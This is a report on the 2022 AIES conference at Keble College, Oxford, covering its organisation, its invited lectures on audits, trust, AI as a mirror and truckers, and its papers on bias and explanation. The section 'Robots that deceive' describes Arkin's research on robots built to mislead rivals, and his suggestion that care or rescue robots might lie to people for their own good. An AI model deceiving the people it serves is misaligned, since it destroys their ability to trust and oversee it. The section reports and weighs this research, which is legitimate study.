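# AIES 2022: the fifth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Oxford

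## What was AIES 2022, and who organised it?

AIES 2022 was the fifth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, a yearly academic meeting on the moral and social effects of artificial intelligence. It took place at Keble College, Oxford, and online from 1 to 3 August 2022. Two learned societies founded the series in 2018: the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), acting through SIGAI, its special interest group on AI, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Oxford conference was the first in the series held outside the United States, and the first that people could attend in person since the one in New York in February 2020.

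AIES is mainly a conference on AI ethics and governance, though people who worry about existential risk have had some connection with it since its first year. AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use AI systems, and what they owe to those the systems affect. AI governance means the laws, institutions and norms that steer how people build and use AI, and the study of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and some researchers count advanced AI among its possible causes.

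### Two societies and four disciplines

The series began with ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*, a notice dated 20 September 2017 that gave authors about six weeks to submit papers for a first meeting in New Orleans the following February. In the first call for papers, AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, the founders listed their concerns: value alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), the handling of data and the bias in it, regulation, and job losses. They argued that computer scientists could not settle these matters alone and would need philosophers, economists, lawyers, psychologists and historians.

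That view shaped how they staffed the conference. Programme chairs find the reviewers and decide which papers to accept, and AIES has several, drawn from different fields. A retrospective on the first meeting, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists four areas with a chair for each, including the economist Jason Furman of Harvard for AI and jobs and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University for AI and law. By 2022 the four areas were computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. The people deciding whether to accept a paper therefore include someone from its own field, such as a lawyer for a legal paper.

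The New Orleans meeting sold out, with over 300 people registered. According to the cover of AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), its sponsors included IBM, DeepMind, PricewaterhouseCoopers and two organisations that fund work on existential risk: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute.

For the Oxford meeting, AIES's *Program Guide* (2022) lists ten chairs, with the affiliations they held or gave at the time.

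| Role | Name | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| General co-chair | Vincent Conitzer | Duke University |
| General co-chair | John Tasioulas | University of Oxford |
| Programme co-chair | Matthias Scheutz | Tufts University |
| Programme co-chair | Ryan Calo | University of Washington |
| Programme co-chair | Martina Mara | Johannes Kepler University Linz |
| Programme co-chair | Annette Zimmermann | University of York |
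| Student programme chair | Brent Venable | University of West Florida |
| Student programme chair | Emmanuelle Burton | University of Illinois Chicago |
| Student programme chair | Theodore Lechterman | University of Oxford |
| Virtual experience chair | Wenbin Zhang | Carnegie Mellon University |

The four programme chairs each come from one of the four areas. Scheutz is a computer scientist who works on robots, Calo is a law professor, Mara is a psychologist who studies how people respond to machines, and Zimmermann is a political philosopher. Zimmermann seems to have joined late, as an earlier version of AIES's *Call for Papers* lists only the other three.

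### What Oxford's part amounted to

Tasioulas was then the director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, but the evidence is too weak to describe the conference as the Institute's own.

Oxford announced the Institute for Ethics in AI in June 2019, after a gift of £150 million from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the private equity firm Blackstone. The money was also for a building to house all of the university's humanities subjects, as Kirka (2019) reported for the Associated Press, though accounts of the gift often attach the whole sum to the Institute. The university named Tasioulas as first director, along with a team of seven philosophers, in *Inaugural director and academic team appointed to Institute for Ethics in AI*. He was to arrive from King's College London in October 2020. The Institute belongs to the Philosophy Faculty and opened formally in February 2021 with a panel on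 AI in a democratic culture. According to University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI*, its guiding idea is that serious thought about AI needs a grounding in philosophy and the humanities, and its two main themes are human rights and democracy. The Institute has since moved into the new humanities building.

The Institute was eighteen months old when AIES came to Oxford, and its director shared the conference's top post. Lechterman, also at Oxford, was one of three people in charge of the student programme. Keble College provided the lecture theatre, dining hall and bedrooms. The Institute announced in *AI, Ethics, and Society Conference (AIES)* that the event would take place "at the University of Oxford" and gave the registration dates, but did not call itself the host, organiser or funder. Its website lists the Institute's own events separately from related ones, and the conference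 appears on the page *AI Ethics-Related Events at Oxford*, next to an evening of films from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities and Reuben College. In the programme guide, AAAI thanks the chairs, including Tasioulas, for creating and planning the meeting.

The fairest description seems to be that AAAI and ACM brought their conference to Oxford and the director of the Institute helped to lead it. The Institute may have done more, but its public notices don't establish that.

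### How a paper got in

The submission deadline was originally 22 February 2022. The final version of AIES's *Call for Papers* moved it to 1 March but kept 18 April as the date authors would learn the result. Papers had to be six to ten pages long, including figures but not references. The organisers estimated this at no more than about 8,000 words. Papers already published or accepted by a journal or archival conference were not eligible.

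Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. To find suitable reviewers, the organisers asked authors to state each paper's main disciplines on its first page. At least one author of each accepted paper had to register, attend and present.

AIES 2022 let authors publish a one-page abstract in the proceedings instead of their accepted paper, an option that would be unusual at most computing conferences. The abstract linked to the full text, and authors promised to keep that link working for at least two years. Reviewers still received a full paper of the usual length and judged it by the usual criteria.

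AIES offered the abstract option because it wanted to include philosophers and lawyers, whose fields publish differently from computer science. In computer science, a paper in the proceedings of a good conference is normally the finished product, and researchers build their careers on such papers. Philosophers and lawyers build theirs on articles in journals and law reviews, and some journals will not consider work that has already appeared in proceedings, even in a preliminary form. Without the abstract option, a philosopher whose paper AIES accepted could have ended up with a publication that colleagues hardly count and been unable to submit the work to those journals.

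Few authors seem to have used the option, however. Of the 77 contributed papers that dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, lists under *AIES 2022*, only three are one page long. Either most authors came from fields where proceedings count, or those from other fields were content to publish there anyway.

The organisers chose the interaction of humans and AI as the theme for 2022 and described it through a long list of questions. The first was "How should AI systems talk to humans?" Others concerned whether an AI system may nudge and persuade people, how far it must explain its decisions in terms they can follow, and what goes wrong when it manages people. The organisers also welcomed work outside the theme, on any ethical or social issue that AI raises. Their call listed more than twenty example topics, ranging from surveillance and environmental impact to labour markets, geopolitics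 and literature. One was the "meaningful control, safety, and security of AI", and another was highly advanced or human-level AI, so authors interested in existential risk had an explicit, if brief, invitation to submit.

### Three days at Keble

AIES 2022 had a single track, so all the talks were given to the same audience. Larger conferences run many sessions at once, and a lawyer can choose to attend only those on law. At Keble, a legal scholar who stayed in the O'Reilly Theatre also heard talks on word embeddings (the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words) and feminist metaethics.

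Monday and Tuesday followed the same schedule. Each day had three 45-minute invited talks, each followed by 15 minutes of questions, and two one-hour sessions of lightning talks, in which authors summarised their accepted papers in a few minutes each. Other authors showed posters in Zoom rooms during the two-hour lunch break. A reception with posters ran from 5.30 to 7.30 in the evening in the college's Arco Building, where visitors could question authors for as long as they liked.

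The guide lists 52 papers in four lightning sessions totalling four hours. Fifteen of them were in the hour on Tuesday morning, which left at most four minutes for each, including changeovers. The six invited speakers were each scheduled for an hour, including questions, though AIES marks one talk, on Tuesday morning, as cancelled. Some papers had no slot on the stage. Baobao Zhang's study of whether the threat of automation changes people's policy preferences, for instance, appears only among the online posters.

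On Wednesday morning, 31 graduate students had 75 minutes for lightning talks, under two and a half minutes each, followed by an hour of posters, closing remarks and a farewell lunch. Their topics included automated Kantian ethics, oversight of autonomous weapons, memorisation in language models and legal personhood for AI from an African perspective. In AIES's *Call for Papers (Students)*, the organisers offered students not only a chance to show work in progress but also free registration, a meeting with a senior scholar as mentor, and money for travel or a room in Keble. The amount depended on how far students had to come and what their own universities would pay. Sponsors covered part of the cost of this support and helped to lower the registration fee for everyone else.

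The dblp record for the proceedings gives the wrong conference dates, 19 to 21 May 2021, which are those of the fourth edition, held online. It correctly lists the city and the six editors, who are the general and programme chairs. Citations copied from the record will date the Oxford meeting more than fourteen months too early.

### The series since 2022

AIES met next in Montreal in August 2023, then in San Jose, California, in October 2024, Madrid in October 2025 and Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October 2026. Several contributors to the Oxford conference had roles in later ones. Zimmermann was an invited speaker in Montreal, as was Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had presented a paper on algorithmic fairness and structural injustice at Keble. Lechterman was among the speakers in Madrid, where AIES (2025) announced Miriam Fernandez and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as the two keynote speakers. Aylin Caliskan,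 a co-author of three of the 2022 papers, was a programme co-chair for Malmö, according to AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2026).

The conference has grown a good deal since Oxford. The Oxford proceedings end at page 920, including student abstracts, while the main papers from Malmö run past page 2,400 in the last volume (AAAI, 2026). Authors could take part in the Oxford conference by Zoom, but AAAI required them to present in person for 2026.

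ACM remains a partner in name, but AAAI does more of the visible work. ACM published the 2022 proceedings, while the AAAI Press now publishes the conference's proceedings. The 2026 call, as reposted by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, is titled *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, without ACM, and AAAI calls AIES one of its flagship conferences. However, the call also uses the name "AAAI/ACM AIES'2026", the conference's home page and proceedings still include both societies in the name, and ACM members can still claim the members' rate.

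At least three papers won awards in Malmö. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, who gave ten language models the same sentences in four varieties of English and compared how the models described the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Timo Freiesleben received a best paper award for work on contestability, people's ability to challenge an algorithm's decision (MCML, *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability*, 2026). Benjamin Lange won the award for law and policy. He argues that companies that develop AI assistants owe users the duties of a fiduciary, someone legally obliged to act in another's interest, because the companies control what the assistants remember and how hard the assistants work to keep a user engaged (MCML, *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Benjamin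 Lange*, 2026).

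## What did the invited speakers argue?

Five of the six invited speakers lectured at Keble. They approached the year's theme, humans and AI, through auditing, robotics, philosophy, psychology and the sociology of work. None of them focused on existential risk.

The cancelled lecture was "The Limits of Fairness" by Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist then at the Mozilla Foundation. Its abstract is still in the proceedings, and AIES's *Invited Speakers* (2022) still lists Birhane with the other five speakers, so a count from either source gives six keynotes, including the cancelled one.

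Michael Paulus, the university librarian at Seattle Pacific University, attended the conference and wrote *Conference Report from AI, Ethics and Society* for AI and Faith. He covered each lecture in only a few sentences, but the speakers explained their reasoning more fully in abstracts, papers and books.

### Why audits often change nothing

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the conference with a talk on the gap between auditing an algorithm and holding someone accountable for it. An audit compares how a system behaves with how it should behave. Paulus reported from the talk that audits can push a company to reform or withdraw a harmful algorithm, but Raji was concerned about how often practical obstacles get in the way.

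*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the full case, and was also on the programme as a lightning talk the next morning. It focuses on third-party audits, carried out by people who neither built the system nor work for its owner. Such outsiders exposed many of the best-known failures of AI. The US standards agency NIST, for example, tested face recognition software regularly for years without comparing its errors across demographic groups. It made the comparison only after two researchers published their own audit, *Gender Shades*. NIST then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

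The laws under discussion in 2022 mostly left companies to audit themselves or choose their own auditors. Raji and colleagues object that employees who find something damaging need their employer's permission to publish it. Companies also tend to check for what worries their customers. For example, a firm that sells policing software will listen to the police, whose concerns may be quite different from those of the people they police.

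Outsiders are free to criticise but often can't see the system. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed its critics. Auditors whom a company invites in may not see much more. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit that covered the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

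Raji and colleagues consider auditors' lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as an excuse, since every audit system they surveyed in other industries gives auditors some privileged access. Access can also be indirect, as when NIST tests face recognition models through a software interface without companies having to hand them over.

### What other industries have learned about auditors

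Most of *Outsider Oversight* surveys evidence from fields that have used audits for decades. The strongest evidence is about who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the firm they audited did. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose a lenient one. Familiarity also seems to matter. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient in places they had inspected before.

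The auditing of the energy company Enron is a cautionary example from finance. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, and many people blame the firm's fear of losing that income for accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. One study found that the board's inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

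The lessons from health and food safety are about finding problems and judging them consistently. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at their next inspection, and unannounced visits gave better information about care than announced ones. Food safety inspectors disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code to identical conditions. Training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

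Some popular remedies have weaker support. Studies of requiring companies to change auditors at regular intervals show mixed results, because an auditor who stays also learns how the company works. Evidence that licensing improves the quality of a profession is limited too, which is one reason Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body.

They propose several institutions on this basis:

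- A national incident reporting system would collect complaints about algorithms and help regulators decide what to audit. Its designers would have to correct for who complains, as residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods report fewer problems with their streets.
- An audit oversight board, modelled on the one for finance, would set standards and discipline auditors who broke them. A regulator or accrediting body could also choose the auditor, or a central fund could pay.
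- Accredited auditors would have access to the systems they examine. Journalists, law firms and public interest groups could qualify as well as academics.
- A register would hold every audit report and release at least a summary, publicly or to people whose requests pass a check.

Raji had presented an earlier version at Stanford in November 2021. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes three parts: the reporting system, the board, and a legal duty to give data to certified auditors through a regulator.

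Lessons from environmental and financial auditing may not carry over to algorithms. Someone else can check an environmental auditor's report by measuring the pollution again, but nobody can directly measure whether a hiring algorithm is fair. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* makes the related argument that fairness metrics can mask structural harm.

Raji and colleagues' partial answer is to ask narrower questions. For example, an auditor can ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased, which is too broad a question to be useful. This works well where the law already contains a standard, but much less well where no one has agreed what safe or fair behaviour would be. They concede that their proposals may depend on one another, since access may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

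Other studies support the pessimism in the title of Raji's lecture, "From Algorithmic Audits to Actual Accountability". Two months before the lecture, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits. Their paper, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, found auditing so poorly defined that outsiders could hardly verify a claim to have been audited. Ojewale, Vecchione and Raji (2024) compared audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), including Birhane and Raji, interviewed auditors about their tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* and concluded that doing an audit well remained extremely difficult.

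### Outside audits in late 2026

Outside auditing has since moved from academic proposals into law and government policy. By 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act both provided for audits of large online platforms. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned that established accountancy firms might take over the work and reduce it to a standard product.

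The main development in the United States is a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with the White House at the end of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The accord is not legally binding, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). On 3 December the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters story that also ran as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that they have until January for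 control standards and board reviews.

The accord's design is weak so far by the standards of *Outsider Oversight*. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that did worst in the pollution and car studies. Raji and colleagues warned that if the company also decides what the auditor may see, and little has to happen after the audit, the result may in practice be the same as a company auditing itself. The accord could still avoid that, depending on what access the auditors get and who reads their findings.

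Professional auditors have made similar complaints. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's treatment of auditors a giant loophole and asked who would audit them. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) wants rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both have a commercial interest, since Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and strict entry rules would favour established firms. But the experience of finance after Enron independently supports the case for overseeing auditors.

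### Robots that deceive

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, spoke about machines that deliberately mislead people or other machines. According to Paulus, Arkin stressed that we need to talk openly about technologies that are undesirable but sometimes necessary.

The lecture had the same title as *Robots that Need to Mislead*, a short 2012 paper by Arkin on research for the US Navy. In it, he defined deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and described three attempts to build it into robots.

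One was a game of hide-and-seek between robots. The hiding robot first works out whether it and the seeker are in conflict and whether their actions affect each other, because deception is useful only if both are true. It then builds a simple model of what the seeker can perceive and do, and picks the action that will lead the seeker to the wrong conclusion. Arkin's group tested this successfully in simulation and on real robots.

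The other two came from animals. Tree squirrels normally patrol the places where they have stored food, but when a rival is near they visit empty stores instead. Simulated robots that copied this behavior protected their stores for longer. Some birds drive off predators by mobbing them, and a weak bird that joins the mob is bluffing, because it would be easy to catch. In Arkin's simulations, bluffing was the best strategy when the bluffers brought the mob up to the minimum size needed to make a predator flee. In smaller mobs, complete honesty led to the fewest deaths.

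In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), Arkin asked whether it is ever justified for robots to deceive. War is the easiest case, as armies have always used deception and the US Army has a field manual on it. Arkin also suggested that a rescue robot might lie to calm someone who is panicking, or that a care robot might mislead a patient with dementia for their own good. A follower of Kant would say that lying is wrong even then. Arkin set out both views and declined to choose between them.

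A more practical objection seems stronger, which is that techniques from military research may spread, and people who know that robots can lie have a reason to distrust the honest ones. Arkin raised this danger but proposed only discussion and possible guidelines. Researchers had no such guidelines in 2018. By the time of the Oxford lecture, the engineering association IEEE had produced some on deception, and Paulus cites them as the sort of consensus that discussion can lead to. The experiments do little to settle the ethics. They show that deception helps the deceiver in brief, simple conflicts, which few people would have doubted, and Arkin wrote that the squirrel result was no surprise.

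### AI as a mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that AI reflects people but leaves a great deal out. Researchers in AI ethics had already shown that AI systems reproduce human vices such as bias and a taste for misinformation. In the abstract of *The AI Mirror*, Vallor accepts this but warns against concluding that AI has captured humanity in software. She compares AI to a glass mirror, which shows a person's surface but not their smell, depth, fear or hope.

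On this view, AI leaves things out because developers train it to pick up patterns in records of what people have said and done. Those records don't contain the intentions and desires behind the actions, or people's hopes for the future. Paulus also recalled Vallor describing a human ability to realise "anti-patterns", which presumably means acting against the pattern of one's own past. Vallor named theology among the relevant disciplines, though Paulus believed that no theologians were in the room.

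The lecture became a book of nearly the same title in 2024. In an interview with New Humanist (2024), Vallor called AI systems "mathematical mirrors of our minds" and rejected the idea that they are a new kind of mind that will soon surpass people. The metaphor doesn't really support the prediction that AI won't soon surpass people, because a system could lack hopes and intentions and still do most tasks better than people can. Since the interview, AI has overtaken specialists at a growing number of tasks.

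Reviewers disagreed about Vallor's *The AI Mirror*. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, found it lucid and ambitious, and thought its decisive argument was that AI is backward-looking, while people have to decide what to become. Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, discussed distortion and vanity, since the mirror also flatters those who look into it. The reviewer in Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves* had admired Vallor's first book, *Technology and the Virtues*, and had hoped for more from this one.

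The hardest cases for Vallor's thesis are systems that don't learn from human records. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games. Developers now train language models partly by rewarding them for correct answers, which can lead a model to methods that appear nowhere in its training text. So AI isn't confined to reflecting the past. Vallor could reply that people still chose the goals, and that finding a new way to win at Go is different from deciding what is worth wanting. She could keep her ethical argument that way, but she would have to give up the mirror as a general description of AI.

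### Trust and local norms

Bertram Malle, a Brown University psychologist who studies how people judge robots, began Tuesday's completed lectures by asking what would make an artificial agent worthy of trust. He thought the usual answers in 2022, fairness and explanation, were too abstract. Several of the conference's papers were about one or the other.

According to Paulus, Malle argued that designers must translate values such as fairness into concrete norms that belong to a particular community. A robot can't act on "be fair" alone, because nurses, referees and parents all try to be fair but follow different rules about whom to attend to first and what to say. Concrete norms would also improve a robot's explanations, since it can justify an action by citing a norm its listeners share, while an account of its calculations only describes how the action came about. Malle had discussed the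 same concerns, including which norms suit a robot in which setting, in the Machine Ethics podcast episode *Social robots with Bertram Malle*.

Some philosophers think the project rests on a mistake. They argue that trusting a friend means counting on the friend's goodwill, which a machine doesn't have. If trust means only expecting something to work, then a trustworthy AI system is just a reliable one. *Keep Trusting* (2023) answers that trust in AI and trust between people are distinct notions with a common core, and that people who rely on AI have to consider the values in its design as well as how often it fails. Malle's norms fit this answer quite well, because a system can be perfectly reliable at something that the people around it consider wrong.

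The reference to a community seems harder to defend, because communities overlap and disagree, and some have unjust norms. The police and the residents of a neighbourhood may both have clear expectations of the same software, so someone still has to decide whose expectations count.

### Truckers with machines in the cab

Karen Levy, a sociologist and legal scholar at Cornell University, gave the last lecture, on long-haul truck drivers in the United States. In the abstract of *RoboTruckers*, Levy argues that public discussion of AI and trucking misses what is already happening to drivers who still have jobs. Most of that discussion is about drivers losing their jobs to self-driving trucks.

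Trucking firms have been adding devices that monitor the driver's body. Caps track brain waves and head position, vests measure heart rate, and cameras check the eyelids for signs of fatigue. When the driver's attention slips, a device may flash a light or jolt the seat, and may send a report to the dispatcher or the driver's family. Levy calls this a "compelled hybridization", meaning that drivers must work as part human and part machine whether or not they want to.

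This is one half of the double threat in Levy's title, and automation is the other. Paulus reported that Levy described automation as a slope rather than a cliff, with machines gradually taking over parts of the work and mixing with human labour. The lecture drew on a chapter of Levy's book on surveillance in trucking, *Data Driven*, which came out later in 2022. In *RoboTruckers*, a draft of that chapter, Levy (2021) wrote that monitoring had become ubiquitous over fifteen years and had weakened truckers' autonomy, professional culture and ability to earn a living.

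Employers defend the devices as a safety measure, and a tired driver in a heavy lorry is certainly dangerous. But crashes rose after the government made electronic logs of driving hours mandatory, according to *Truckers aren’t too enthused about an AI revolution* (2022), for which Marketplace interviewed Levy. The rise doesn't prove that the logs caused crashes, but it counts against assuming that more monitoring makes roads safer. The economist Aldo Geuna, who responded to the draft, suggested in *RoboTruckers* that sensors in the seat could also offer the driver a health check. Whether drivers would welcome that probably depends on who receives the results.

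Others expect far more displacement than Levy does. A study that Working Partnerships USA commissioned with the UC Berkeley Labor Center found that many technology companies were working towards having driverless trucks do most long-distance motorway driving while people drive on local roads. According to the study, the remaining work could become low-wage gig work. If so, many drivers would keep a job but lose the better-paid long-distance work.

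Driverless trucks have since reached public roads. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put a human observer in that seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, though the software still did the driving. The episode fits Levy's picture of a slow and untidy change. It also gives some support to those who expect displacement, because an observer who doesn't drive is much easier to remove than a driver. Levy was still giving the lecture under the same title that autumn, at the Munk School's *RoboTruckers* (2025) event in Toronto.

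## What did the accepted papers find, and did any win an award?

Fairness and bias was the largest subject at AIES 2022. Several papers on it concluded that deleting race or gender from the data doesn't stop an AI system from treating groups differently. There seems to be no public record of a best paper award that year, although AIES gave awards in its first year and in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

### What the papers were about

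dblp lists 77 contributed papers and 31 student abstracts. The true number of papers is probably 78. The papers run in alphabetical order by first author, and the list jumps from page 170 to page 181 between Caliskan and Chen. Ilaria Canavotto's paper on teaching computers to reason about norms would fit that gap, and AIES's programme guide includes it among the online posters.

AIES did not group the 77 papers by subject. In the table, this report's author has assigned each paper one subject based only on its title. Other readers would classify some papers differently.

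| Subject | Papers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 25 | Racial disparities in the enforcement of US marijuana laws |
| Explanation | 9 | How cognitive biases affect people who use AI explanations |
| Audits, regulation and company practice | 9 | What ethical AI development costs start-ups |
| Moral decision-making and responsibility | 9 | Artificial moral advisers |
| Online platforms, profiling and privacy | 7 | Political advertising on Facebook, Google and TikTok |
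| Work and hiring | 5 | Workers' autonomy under algorithmic management |
| Long-term risk | 3 | Current AI as a possible existential risk factor |
| Other | 10 | Routes for rubbish lorries |

About a third of the papers are in the fairness and bias row, and at least three in other rows also deal with fairness. The papers only loosely match the year's theme, the interaction of humans and AI. Only about a dozen titles are directly about how people respond to AI systems or work with them, for example whether people trust advice more when they think it comes from AI.

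Very few of the accepted papers were about large language models. None of the 77 titles mentions one, though three mention word embeddings, an older technique. Some papers discuss text generators without naming them in the title, so the real share is a little higher. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four months after the conference, but GPT-3 had already been available for two years. One student, Katherine Lee, gave a talk on memorisation in language models, their tendency to reproduce passages of their training text.

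Lee's talk is not among the student abstracts in the proceedings. The guide and dblp each list 31 students, but only 23 are on both lists. Of the eight students with an abstract but no talk on the Wednesday, four had online posters on the Tuesday. The abstracts cover government more than the main papers do. María Carolina Jiménez wrote about whether opaque automated decisions can be legitimate in a democracy, Jana Misic about how such decisions might let officials dominate citizens, and Savvina Daniil about recommendation systems in public libraries.

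Few authors came from industry. An attendee who looked up every speaker's institution for Unitary's *How diverse is an AI ethics conference* (2022) found company authors on only 6 of 125 talks. That total seems too high, since the guide lists 88 talks including the invited ones, but the share is small with either total. American institutions dominated the main sessions, while the student talks were more European.

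### Bias that survives the removal of race

Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested whether AI systems equate being American with being white, an association psychologists had already found in people. They tested CLIP, SLIP and BLIP, three models that learn from pictures paired with text, using standardised photographs of people who identified themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or white.

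Their main method was an embedding association test. These models represent both pictures and words as embeddings (lists of numbers), and the closer a picture's embedding is to a word's, the more strongly the model associates the two. The test measures how close one group's photographs are, on average, to a set of words, subtracts the same figure for another group, and divides the difference by the spread across all the photographs. White faces were closer to words that people use for their own group and to words about patriotism and being born in America, but further from words about treating people of all races equally.

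The association also affected what the models did:

- Asked about the photographs, BLIP identified 97 percent of the white people as American and 3 percent of the Asian people.
- Asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53 percent of the Asian people. For white people it always named an American state.
- When it wrote captions, it mentioned race for up to 36 percent of the Asian people and never for the white people.
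- An image generator guided by CLIP, told to turn each photograph into "an American person", lightened the skin of every group. For Black people the change was 35 percent, measured by the brightness of the pixels.

A photograph of a face contains no reliable information about citizenship, so these questions have no right answers. The differences between groups still indicate bias, because a model that was only guessing would guess at similar rates for every group. The evidence is limited to three models and one set of posed portraits. The figures describe the systems of 2022, and newer models have replaced them in most uses. Researchers are still studying bias in AI models, including in the work on dialect bias that won the prize in Malmö.

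In *Write It Like You See It*, Hammaad Adam, Ming-Ying Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit references to race from clinical notes, the free text that doctors and nurses write about patients. They then trained models to predict each patient's self-reported race from the redacted notes. The models could do this, but human experts who read the same notes could not.

This matters because a hospital that wanted a fair system might well redact the notes, ask a clinician to check them, and conclude that the system couldn't discriminate. Adam and colleagues then simulated biased treatment decisions, and a model trained on redacted notes still reproduced the bias in its recommendations. The simulation shows that this harm is possible, but not how often real hospitals cause it. The ability to detect race also doesn't prove that staff write about patients with prejudice, since the notes may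 differ partly because the patients have different illnesses.

Facebook provided something close to a natural experiment on the same point. One of its advertising tools found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and in 2019 the company settled a lawsuit by offering a version that ignored certain sensitive features. Advertisers could use both versions, which allowed Piotr Sapiezynski, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2022) to compare them in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They found that the modified version could still produce audiences skewed by gender, age and race. Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth argued, more philosophically, that recruitment software vendors who promise to "strip" race and gender from an application misunderstand both, because neither is a separate attribute that software can remove from a person's history. Unitary's attendee thought one of the conference's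 strongest conclusions was that simply removing sensitive attributes doesn't work.

The usual technical explanation is that other data, such as a postcode, a hobby or a turn of phrase, can act as proxies for the deleted field. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that the problem goes deeper, because algorithmic fairness, as researchers then practised it, did not account for structural injustice. The term comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used it for harms that arise when many people follow ordinary rules and pursue ordinary aims, without any one of them doing something obviously wrong. A lender's algorithm can pass a mathematical test of fairness between two groups while housing and labour markets continue to make one of them poorer. Kasirzadeh proposes "responsible algorithmic fairness", which would take such background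 conditions into account. She says she takes only some steps towards it, and an engineer would still need to know which injustices a particular system ought to correct.

Unitary's attendee saw hardly any research on bias that covered non-binary people and thought the discussion of race centred on the United States, with little about groups such as the Roma in Eastern Europe.

### Explanations do not make people better at using AI

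Many proposals for trustworthy AI assume that people make better decisions when a system explains its advice. Experiments testing this had produced conflicting results by 2022, and Max Schemmer, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined them statistically in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people working alone but no better than people who received the advice without an explanation, so the benefit apparently came from the advice.

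Suppose an AI system is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. Someone who always follows it will also get 80 right. To do better, that person must reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. An explanation of the system's advice is therefore useful only if it makes wrong advice look worse than right advice, but many explanations make all advice look more convincing.

Schemmer and colleagues called their synthesis initial. The experiments used different tasks, types of explanation and participants, so an average effect near zero could hide some explanations that help and others that harm. Schemmer and colleagues also found signs that people worked better with AI on text than on other kinds of data. Other papers at Keble suggested how explanations might cause harm. Charles Wan, Rodrigo Belo and Leid Zejnilovic, for instance, argued that explanations can bias the decisions they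 are supposed to inform.

Later research has mostly supported the negative result. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments for *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. The latter is now more common, because AI has become better than people at many more tasks since those experiments.

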